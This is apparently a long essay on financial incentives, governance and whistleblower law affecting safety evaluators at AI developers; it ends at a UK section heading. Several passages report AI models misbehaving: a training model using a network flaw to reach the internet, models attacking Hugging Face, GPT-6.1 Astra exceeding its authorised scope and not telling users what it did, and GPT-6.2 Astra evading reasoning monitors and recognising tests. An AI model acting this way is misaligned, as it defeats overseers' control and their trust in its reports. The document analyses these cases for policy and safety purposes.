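In a 10b5-1 plan, which most companies require only of senior managers, an employee states in writing how many shares she will sell, at what price and on what date. She must then wait at least 30 days before selling, though Anthropic has set the minimum at 60 days for many of its staff. They can make a plan only in a five-day period around each set of quarterly results. Many employees will be unable to sell most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

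On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked whether it would lead to an exodus of staff. The weeks since are a poor test. A long-serving researcher who sold $800,000 of shares on the first day might have felt able to leave, but a colleague with a tenth as many would have received $80,000 before tax. Spring 2027 will be a better test. Even then, the listing will have made leaving much easier for long-serving staff than for recent recruits. If the median employee has been at Anthropic for nine months, as one investor estimates, and has a grant like the one in the example, more than 80 per cent of it has yet to vest.

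The lock-up also covers former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which describes a version of the prospectus from before the company set its final price. An employee can't sell her shares sooner by resigning, so the lock-up gives her little reason to stay. But it does give her a financial motive to hold back any damaging criticism until she has sold, because the share price depends partly on what people think of the company.

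The seven co-founders have to keep most of their shares for longer, until shortly after the third-quarter 2027 results or for 365 days, whichever ends sooner, though they can transfer up to 29 per cent earlier. The people with the most say over launches will therefore have a very large stake in the share price throughout Anthropic's first year as a listed company.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but closer to $1 trillion nine days later. If its value fell to $1 trillion, an employee who held $10 million of shares on the first evening would have $5.7 million left. Coxon spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing, but it would be hard to show that he or any other critic affected the price. Technology shares in Asia and the United States were falling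 at the same time, and investors feared that insiders would sell (Gulf News, *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*). Colleagues who have just lost millions on paper may still blame a critic.

### What a listed company tells its staff

Plans that schedule share sales in advance could help safety staff in one way. Mint reports that these plans are meant to let executives talk more openly with employees about sensitive matters, with less risk that someone will trade on the information. Without them, managers might tell fewer people about a failed safety test.

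The plans also prevent an evaluator who discovers a serious danger from quickly selling her shares before she reports it. She can't profit from the secret, which is fair to other investors, but she would lose money if her report lowered the share price. She may therefore prefer to see the problem fixed quietly. That would do no harm if her managers fix it, but if they don't, she has more to lose by taking her concern further.

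Criticism of one company's work is much more likely to affect its share price than criticism of AI in general. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization". An employee who says in public that AI could kill everyone is therefore telling investors nothing new, but evidence that Anthropic had missed a dangerous capability in one of its models would be new to them. Shares may therefore leave staff free to discuss extinction while discouraging the specific criticism of their own employer that outsiders most need to hear. Confidentiality rules have the same effect, so finding this pattern would not prove that money was the cause.

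### Pledges to charity

Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reported in the autumn that about half of Anthropic's employees pledge shares to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which cites TechCrunch's figures. TechCrunch estimated that employees might have pledged about $23 billion. The co-founders have promised 80 per cent of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the issue price.

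Someone who pledges her shares to charity has less of her own money at stake, so she ought to find it easier to criticise the company. But a fall in the share price would take money from a cause she cares about, and the company's contribution makes that loss larger. Suppose a long-serving evaluator pledges 10,000 shares. With the company's contribution, charities would receive 40,000, worth $3.3 million at the issue price. If her criticism lowered the price by 5 per cent, they would lose about $166,000. If she thinks a good charity can save a life for $5,000, that money could have saved 33 lives. She could therefore have a moral reason to keep quiet that a more selfish colleague would not have.

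The donations should seldom decide the matter, because even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can outweigh saving 33 lives. An evaluator who worries about catastrophe should give them weight only when she thinks her criticism would change almost nothing.

The pledges could also affect the places she might work next. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. An independent research group that expects a large gift of Anthropic shares has its own reason to hope the price stays high. An evaluator who joined such a group to escape that pressure might find some of it there too.

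Anthropic has tied some voting rights to the same pledges. Employees other than the co-founders can hold Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters and no claim on the company's profits, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. In a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi describes these votes as almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged. The arrangement gives more say to people who have promised to part with their wealth, which is a reasonable sign that they care about something besides money, but it also favors people who had a lot of shares to pledge. An evaluator who joined last month would have very few votes, even if she knew a great deal about the newest model.

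### Calculation, motivated belief and selection

Suppose an evaluator with several million dollars in shares says nothing about a rushed launch. She may think the launch is unsafe but stay silent because speaking up could cost her too much money. Or the shares may have changed what she believes, because she could lose money if she concluded that her company is reckless. This is motivated belief, and she would sincerely deny that money influenced her. The shares may also have had no effect, because if the company selects people who already agree with it, she would have thought the launch acceptable even if she owned none.

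These explanations call for different remedies. Protecting an employee's shares from retaliation would help if she is keeping quiet to avoid losing them. It would not help if owning the shares has led her to believe that nothing is wrong, because she would not be aware of any concern to raise. If the cause is selection, the company would need to hire people who disagree with it or ask outsiders to check its decisions.

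An anonymous survey could help show whether staff with shares withhold criticism to protect their stake (calculation), think better of the company because they own shares (motivated belief), or already trusted it when they joined (selection). If they are calculating, they should be more critical in anonymous answers than in meetings. Motivated belief should make even their anonymous answers more favourable as their holdings grow, while selection should make those answers favourable from their first week. Staff who joined a few months apart reach their vesting cliffs, when they receive their first shares, at different times, so a researcher could compare them during the same launch. The results could still be hard to interpret, because people also learn about a company's safety work while their shares vest, and what they learn may give them good reasons to trust it.

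Shares can encourage staff to speak up when doing so protects the share price, though what staff do in public often fits more than one explanation. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees joined the campaign to bring him back. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* notes that they held valuable equity. The dismissal seemed likely to destroy much of the company's valuation of more than $80 billion. Employees may have been protecting their shares, or have come to believe in a leader who was making them rich, or have joined the company because they already trusted him.

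The behavior of Anthropic's staff does not fit easily with the view that shares mainly keep people silent. More than 500 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, although slower progress might have reduced the value of the coming listing. Samuel Marks also wrote that more senior employees were more concerned about AI. Senior people usually own more shares, so if shares made people think AI was safe, they ought to be the least concerned. However, Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and they may have been worried long before they were rich. A person can also be very frightened of AI and still believe that her own company is the best one to build it, a belief that her shares give her a financial reason to hold.

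Zarkesh's remark about his own motivated reasoning is some evidence for motivated belief, but altruists would find it uncomfortable to doubt their work even if the company paid everyone in cash instead of shares.

### An interview question about losing everything

Anthropic has reportedly tried to influence selection directly by asking job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) relays this account from Axios. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that large financial rewards make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that he had honestly answered that he would not be happy.

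Candidates can guess the right answer to this question. Fore also reports that some applicants spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get hired there, and a coach could easily prepare them for the question. Their behaviour after joining would reveal more. For instance, pledging shares to charity costs a person money, though less than it seems if they intended to give that money away anyway.

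The company can learn only part of what it needs to know, even from an honest answer. The question is about a decision that Anthropic's leaders have already made. Somebody might loyally accept that decision and lose everything without complaint, yet never be willing to tell the same leaders they should stop when they want to go on. An evaluator needs to be able to tell them that. It might be better to ask about a time when the candidate told a manager something that was likely to cost them both money.

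Selection also gets harder as a company grows. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it expanded to more than 5,000 staff. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

### When shares and safety point the same way

The strongest argument for paying safety staff in shares is that, if customers avoid companies whose models cause harm, staff have a financial reason to prevent that harm. A spokesperson described Anthropic's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete".

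An evaluator with $4.5 million of vested shares might think that an approaching launch has a 5 per cent chance of causing an incident that would halve the share price. Her expected loss would be $112,500. A month's delay would remove the danger but lower the price by 1 per cent, costing her $45,000. She should want the delay even if she cares only about money, and so should every other shareholder. A lock-up strengthens the incentive, because nobody can sell before the incident happens. Shares probably do encourage people to speak up internally about problems like weak monitoring, which the company can fix and would be embarrassed to have ignored.

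The argument works only for harm that would cost the company money. If criminals use a model to plan an attack and nobody traces it back, the share price doesn't change. The argument also fails for the worst outcomes. thezvi jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if its AI killed everyone. Nobody would be left to lose money, so an investor who thinks only about returns has no reason to pay less for the shares because of that risk. Frontier evaluators work partly on preventing such outcomes, and they can't use the share price to guide that work.

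Anthropic's share price may even rise because of work that some of its safety staff fear. thezvi reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI, the core of the company's business plan, and as claiming that the company would lose to its competitors without it. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. An employee who agreed with them would still gain financially if her shares rose as the company continued that work. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at some cost to shareholders. She could quote that warning when asking for a costly delay.

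Developers could reduce the conflict by changing how they pay evaluators. They might let someone who resigns over a documented safety dispute keep part of her unvested grant, but people who were leaving anyway would then have a reason to find a dispute. Paying evaluators mostly in cash avoids that problem, but they would watch the engineers around them become far wealthier, and the most employable might move to jobs that came with shares. Abolishing the cliff would be simpler, since nobody would then face a sudden loss by leaving in month 4 instead of month 6. Without the cliff, Coxon would have left with a twelfth of his grant if it vested over four years, but he could not have told Axios, as he did, that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

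## Safety roles that rest on company policy, not law

An evaluator who owns no shares still has only the powers her employer gives her. At an AI developer, these come from a company mandate, a set of duties and powers based on company policy, which the employer can change. Some professions have a statutory mandate, under which a law gives the holder of a role duties and powers that her employer cannot withdraw. The frontier developers' published policies and actions in 2026 show fairly well how company mandates work. It is harder to judge how a statutory mandate would affect the person who held it, because the relevant research covers privacy and AI ethics staff elsewhere in the technology industry.

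### What a law can give a role

A law can help someone in an evaluator's position in four ways, though few roles have all four. It can give her a duty, so that a manager who tells her to skip a test is asking her to break the law. It can give her a power, such as a veto over releases. It can forbid her employer to tell her how to do the job, and it can forbid her employer to dismiss her for doing it.

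A data protection officer has a lot of independence but cannot veto her employer's decisions. EU law requires many organisations that handle personal data on a large scale to appoint one, who advises them and checks whether they follow the rules. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the employer must involve her "properly and in a timely manner" in all personal data issues and give her the resources and access she needs. It may not tell her how to carry out her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management. Management can reject her advice and go ahead, though a regulator may later fine the organisation.

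If the people who tested GPT-4o had had the same rights, OpenAI would have had to involve them before it set the launch date. Testers who objected to having only one week to test the model could have complained directly to top management without risking their jobs, though management might still have overruled them.

Article 38 also covers officers whom a company appoints voluntarily, as Thomas Helbing's *Position of the Data Protection Officer* explains, so a company can't weaken the role on the grounds that it didn't have to appoint anyone. Article 38 prohibits conflicts of interest too. A similar rule at an AI developer might stop the head of research from being the one who checks whether the research is safe.

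Under EU medicines law, by contrast, every manufacturer must have at least one qualified person, who can stop a product but has less protection. She certifies that the company made and checked each batch of medicine according to the law and the medicine's authorisation, and the company can't sell the batch without her certificate. The medicines directive has no equivalent of Article 38's protection against dismissal, so a company could replace a qualified person who annoyed its managers. But her successor would need the same qualifications and have the same legal duty, so the company might gain little.

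### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect in July, set out who has a say over risky models. Anthropic's staff assess the models' risks in a Risk Report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust in the table is a group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic and help choose its board.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
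|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Staff, who report on what a model can do and on its safeguards | Internal experts, who assess the risks and draft the Risk Report |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues who comment on the draft, and usually some trusted outsiders |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board and the trust, but their approval is necessary only in special cases |
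| Who can rewrite the policy | Leadership, after the advisory group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power than its place in the procedure might suggest. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so it could decline to reappoint a member who objected to every launch. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster".

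Anthropic's special cases concern "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose much the same danger. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, they receive the report after the chief executive and the officer have decided.

Google DeepMind is harder to place in such a table. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of the company's framework, which covers more kinds of risk and changes how the company assesses them. The announcement, which the company updated in April 2026, is about risks and assessments rather than who has the final say.

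A second table applies the four legal features to the most powerful safety roles at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | Data protection officer | Qualified person | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Advise, and check that the organisation follows the law | Certify every batch | Review reports and make recommendations | Carry out the policy |
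| Power to stop a product | No | Yes | No | Shared with the chief executive |
| Freedom from instructions | Yes | Not spelled out, but the certificate is her own responsibility | No | No |
| Protection from dismissal for doing the job | Yes | None specific to the role | No | No |
| Who can abolish the role | Lawmakers | Lawmakers | OpenAI's leadership | Anthropic's board |

The Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to a qualified person under medicines law, because the officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy a model. The policy has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, which a qualified person cannot do with medicines law.

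Ordinary evaluators have none of these powers, though both companies let them see some of the evidence. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. Anthropic gives the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees (4 per cent of its staff, if it has 5,000) and a lightly redacted version to everyone with regular clearance. Before July 2026, everyone with that clearance received the complete report. Anthropic said that some of the information was too sensitive to keep sharing so widely as the company grew. An evaluator outside the smaller group might lack the detail that would show whether her worry was justified. This is the second loss of power that Bennett found among health workers.

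### Teams and rules that OpenAI removed

OpenAI wrote in its first framework, a beta version from 2023, that its Preparedness team would consult the Superalignment team and other groups about how to reduce the risks it found. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it, and moved some of its members to other groups, according to Carrier Management (2024).

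The beta framework gave the Preparedness team tasks such as testing models, forecasting risks and running safety drills. The 2025 version assigns decision-making responsibilities to the advisory group, the company's leadership and a board committee, but not to a Preparedness team. It also gives safety drills lower priority than continuous attempts to make models misbehave. OpenAI therefore had no published obligation to keep the team, and the 2026 dispute over whether it had disbanded the team was about the company's internal organisation.

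A medicines company that merges its departments still needs a qualified person's certificate for every batch. OpenAI's testing may well have survived its reorganisations, and Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job in the latest one.

OpenAI has also changed its rules for releasing models. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under the 2025 framework, it can release riskier models if their safeguards are good enough. It can also lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Several safety experts praised OpenAI for publishing the new framework, while others objected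 to the changes. An evaluator who once needed only to show that a model was above "medium" risk might now also have to argue about a competitor's model that she can't inspect.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and no longer committed to keeping that promise regardless of what other companies did. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

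A made-up example shows when the argument works. Suppose Anthropic's next model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless competitor's has a 3 per cent chance, for a total of about 5 per cent. If Anthropic pauses, its own risk disappears, but the competitor takes the lead, hurries, and doubles its risk to 6 per cent, so the total rises slightly. But if the competitor is shamed into better safeguards, or a government responds to the pause by requiring them, the competitor's risk might fall to 2 per cent, cutting the total by more than half. Whether a pause reduces the risk therefore depends on how others react, which the company has to guess, and it earns money if it decides to continue.

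The current policy still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic will match their precautions or wait until it can. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably what worries many of its safety staff most. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

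An evaluator who wanted a pause could once have quoted the promise to her managers. Now she would have to win an argument about competitors, or ask whether the case for going ahead depends on marginal risk, because if it does, the board and the trust must approve it. She can also have her concern recorded in the Risk Reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these reports let the company signal that the risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Publishing such a warning is more honest than denying the danger, but staff could find it hard to keep working for a company that then releases the model.

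Rewriting a policy can also make safety work better. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their methods. Evaluators probably welcomed the extra time. A parliament would have taken much longer to correct a badly chosen deadline. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since February 2026.

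### When company rules held

OpenAI's framework affected its model development in August 2026. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt development of a model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability until it has specified the safeguards the model needs. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after it found that its unreleased Astra model might reach that level and after its models had attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

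A company that accepts costs like these is taking its framework seriously. But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, and it decided for itself which safeguards would be enough to let the work continue. A qualified person, by contrast, doesn't write the standard for a batch that is awaiting release. OpenAI had, however, written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became this capable.

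On 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration flaw to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Some work may have stopped for longer, because Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in mid-November that training had only recently resumed, without internet access. OpenAI has built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An evaluator would want to know whether she could give that order.

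The clearest example of tests stopping a release came in late September, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what it had done. OpenAI's leaders acted on the researchers' concerns even though a competitor was close behind. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

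This case shows that leaders sometimes follow safety advice even when the company's framework would let them reject it. But the fault would also have annoyed paying customers, who don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), an interview study of 26 people who worked on AI ethics at American technology companies, found that they could win changes by presenting a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality, while other ethical concerns were much harder to get across. An evaluator could describe a model's disobedience as a product fault, but she could not do that with a danger that no customer would ever notice.

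GPT-6.2 Astra came closer to testing this. OpenAI reported that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read a model's reasoning, and that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI with reporting these results plainly but doubted that its precautions would be enough when it mattered most. Such behaviour makes future tests less trustworthy, and an evaluator might find it more worrying than the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

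InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI complained that its own pause had a competitive cost, and that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic cited much the same problem when it dropped its promise to pause. Both companies slowed down anyway, but only for weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that people at both companies were discussing whether to keep some future models internal or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt.

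### Outside reviewers

Outsiders could make a company's promises harder to ignore, and Zarkesh credited Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The company chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve them, and they must have no financial interest in the company. They can publish their conclusions, except for confidential information. The policy requires a review only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request one.

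An evaluator whose managers have dismissed her concern might be relieved to see an independent expert reach the same conclusion. But she might not see it until after the launch, because reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and then have 30 days to comment. They also have no power to stop a release. Anthropic says it will try to schedule the independent review before the board's.

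### What recent laws add

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law helps evaluators because managers who skip a test that the framework requires may be breaking the law as well as a company promise.

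What she gains depends on which document contains the promise. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and also covers California's requirements in separate documents. The state could presumably enforce the documents written to meet the law more easily than the voluntary ones, which contain many of the commitments safety staff care about.

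New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also puts its main duties on developers. The EU code of practice comes closer to creating a safety role, because companies that sign it agree to make particular people responsible for severe risks. One of them is a senior executive who monitors those risks and does not also run research or products. This separation of duties resembles the GDPR's rule on conflicts of interest. But the company chooses the executive, and signing the code is voluntary. None of these laws gives an evaluator the power to stop a release, though some protect people who report concerns.

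OpenAI's directors have an unusual legal duty to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when they allowed the company to restructure in 2025, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). An evaluator who could address the board might therefore argue that a delay's cost to investors is irrelevant. Most evaluators will never address the board, so they depend on someone else to raise the matter with the directors.

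The board's safety committee is the obvious place to take a safety concern. OpenAI's committee, set up in 2024, at first included Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, so it oversaw some of its own members. Altman left within months, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI standards for the US government. These changes made the committee more independent of management.

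### Would a legal role reduce ethical stress?

A veto like the qualified person's would have removed the main constraint on the GPT-4o testers. If OpenAI had needed a tester's certificate to launch, she could have delayed the launch by withholding it until she was satisfied. She would have had no disjuncture over the schedule and no later guilt about going along with it. An evaluator could also refuse to sign a document that called a risk acceptable when she thought it wasn't, and her managers could not turn to a more obliging colleague who lacked the legal qualification.

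The experience of privacy officers suggests that a formal role does not guarantee influence. Ahlawat and colleagues discuss research by Ari Waldman, who found that technology companies limited privacy staff's contact with product teams and concentrated on paperwork and procedures. He concluded that privacy staff could end up aiding the data collection they were supposed to restrain. Other researchers, however, found that privacy officers had built new norms, internal audits and engineering teams. None of this work measured ethical stress, but someone whose title suggests authority may find it especially painful to learn about a product too late to change it.

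A veto would also bring liability. Suppose a release has a 2 per cent chance of causing an incident that does $1 billion of damage, and delaying it would cost $50 million. The expected damage from release is $20 million, so on these figures it should go ahead. But if the person who certifies it could lose her career or go to court after an incident, and suffers nothing for a needless delay, she has a strong personal reason to refuse. Fenton's social workers complained of having to make "defensible decisions", and a certifier could end up making them too. Some extra caution might be good for the public, but refusing releases she thought were right could be a new source of ethical stress for her.

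An evaluator required by law to decide whether a model is safe would have to do so even when she didn't know the answer. A qualified person compares a batch of medicine with a specification that regulators have already approved, but nobody has an agreed specification for a safe frontier model. An evaluator can now report that her results are ambiguous and leave the decision to someone else. If she had to decide, she would have less moral distress but probably more distress from uncertainty.

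The role could also be lonely. Engineers might stop mentioning small problems to her over lunch if she had a legal duty to act on whatever she heard. They might also worry less about safety themselves, assuming she would catch anything serious. And the company would presumably still choose who held the post, so it could look for someone qualified who seldom objected.

Giving evaluators the protections of a data protection officer might be a better first step than giving them a veto. They would have a right to early involvement, enough time and computing power, and direct access to the board, and their employer could not punish them for their findings. These rights would address most of the GPT-4o testers' complaints without making one person responsible for a catastrophe. Lawmakers could then add a veto for the few dangers with a reasonably clear test, and give it to a panel of three so that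 no one has to refuse alone. The law would have to require the largest developers to appoint evaluators. If it only protected evaluators whom a company had chosen to appoint, as the GDPR protects voluntarily appointed data protection officers, a developer could avoid these obligations by not appointing any.

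## Legal protection for staff who report concerns

An evaluator who cannot stop a release can still report it, and the law may protect her job if she does. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worries safety staff is legal. For example, a company that tests a dangerous model for only a week may not be breaking any law. California's general whistleblower law would not protect an evaluator who reported only that a model was dangerous, while New York's covers reports of substantial risks to public health and safety, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The rules written specifically for frontier staff date only from 2026, so the evidence on them is mostly their texts and interpretations by lawyers and campaigners.

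US federal law has a similar gap. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of a test and attack Hugging Face, and who warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. Federal law protects people who report that the public faces a "substantial and specific danger", but only if they work for the government.

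### What staff can report in California

Under one of SB 53's two levels of protection, any employee can report a breach of the law, including a breach of SB 53 itself. The act requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an engineer can report that a developer skipped a test its framework requires or made a misleading claim about one. A detailed framework therefore gives staff more potential breaches to report, which is a reason for a company to keep its framework vague.

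"Covered employees" can also report a danger when nobody has broken the law. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An evaluator of dangerous capabilities clearly qualifies, but an engineer who trains models probably doesn't, even if they fear the next one. LawAI thinks courts could read the definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators don't qualify at either level. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that she had supported an early draft for its broad protections but found the final text disappointing (*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

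The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
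- evade the control of its developer or user

LawAI points out that this list excludes a cyberattack that a person orders a model to carry out, however large the attack. A risk that could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents might also be excluded. The statute gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so an evaluator who puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent can't be sure that it counts. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting.

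### Proving retaliation

A covered employee can report a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate it. The law doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist, even when the danger is imminent. It may not protect her if she goes to a member of Congress, because it doesn't define "federal authority".

Her employer may not punish her for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. If it does, she can sue, and the court can make the company pay her legal fees. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without her report. Under the text on FindLaw, a judge can also order the company to stop while the case continues, and must consider whether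 the punishment would make her colleagues afraid to speak up.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case to argue that almost no one can prove retaliation. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof would help someone in that position only if she had made a protected report, and concerns about child safety would rarely involve a catastrophic risk.

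California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation. This is less than 0.002 per cent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, which is more than $500 million. A lawsuit is a bigger deterrent, but the employee has to bring it.

### The anonymous channel

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns internally and anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The monthly updates address employees' sense that reporting is futile, as well as their fear of doing it, because an evaluator who keeps hearing that nothing has happened can tell when to go to the attorney general.

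Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. If only six people have seen a test result, a manager who reads a complaint about it can probably guess who wrote the complaint. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

An evaluator needs only "good faith" to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a danger or a breach. Suppose she reports an alarming score in good faith without glancing at the log, which would have shown that the test had crashed. If her manager works out who she is and punishes her, she may have no claim under this section. The law professor Lawrence Lessig has argued that a good-faith standard would make protection simpler, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*.

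### The EU directive and the AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, so long as EU law governs their contracts, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Its definition of a breach includes acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. It also reverses the burden of proof, so an employer who punishes someone after a report has to show another reason for doing so.

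The directive has no general protection for staff who report dangers that break no law. This gap may matter less in practice than in California, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A release that an evaluator considers reckless may well breach that duty.

She can report it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a developer submit documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and reports back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. She can't stay anonymous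 if she uses the Commission's separate tool for complaints about AI, which requires a name and contact details.

Three months is a long wait for someone reporting a concern about a launch next week. The AI Office has had formal powers to investigate and enforce since August, but it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

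### The United Kingdom

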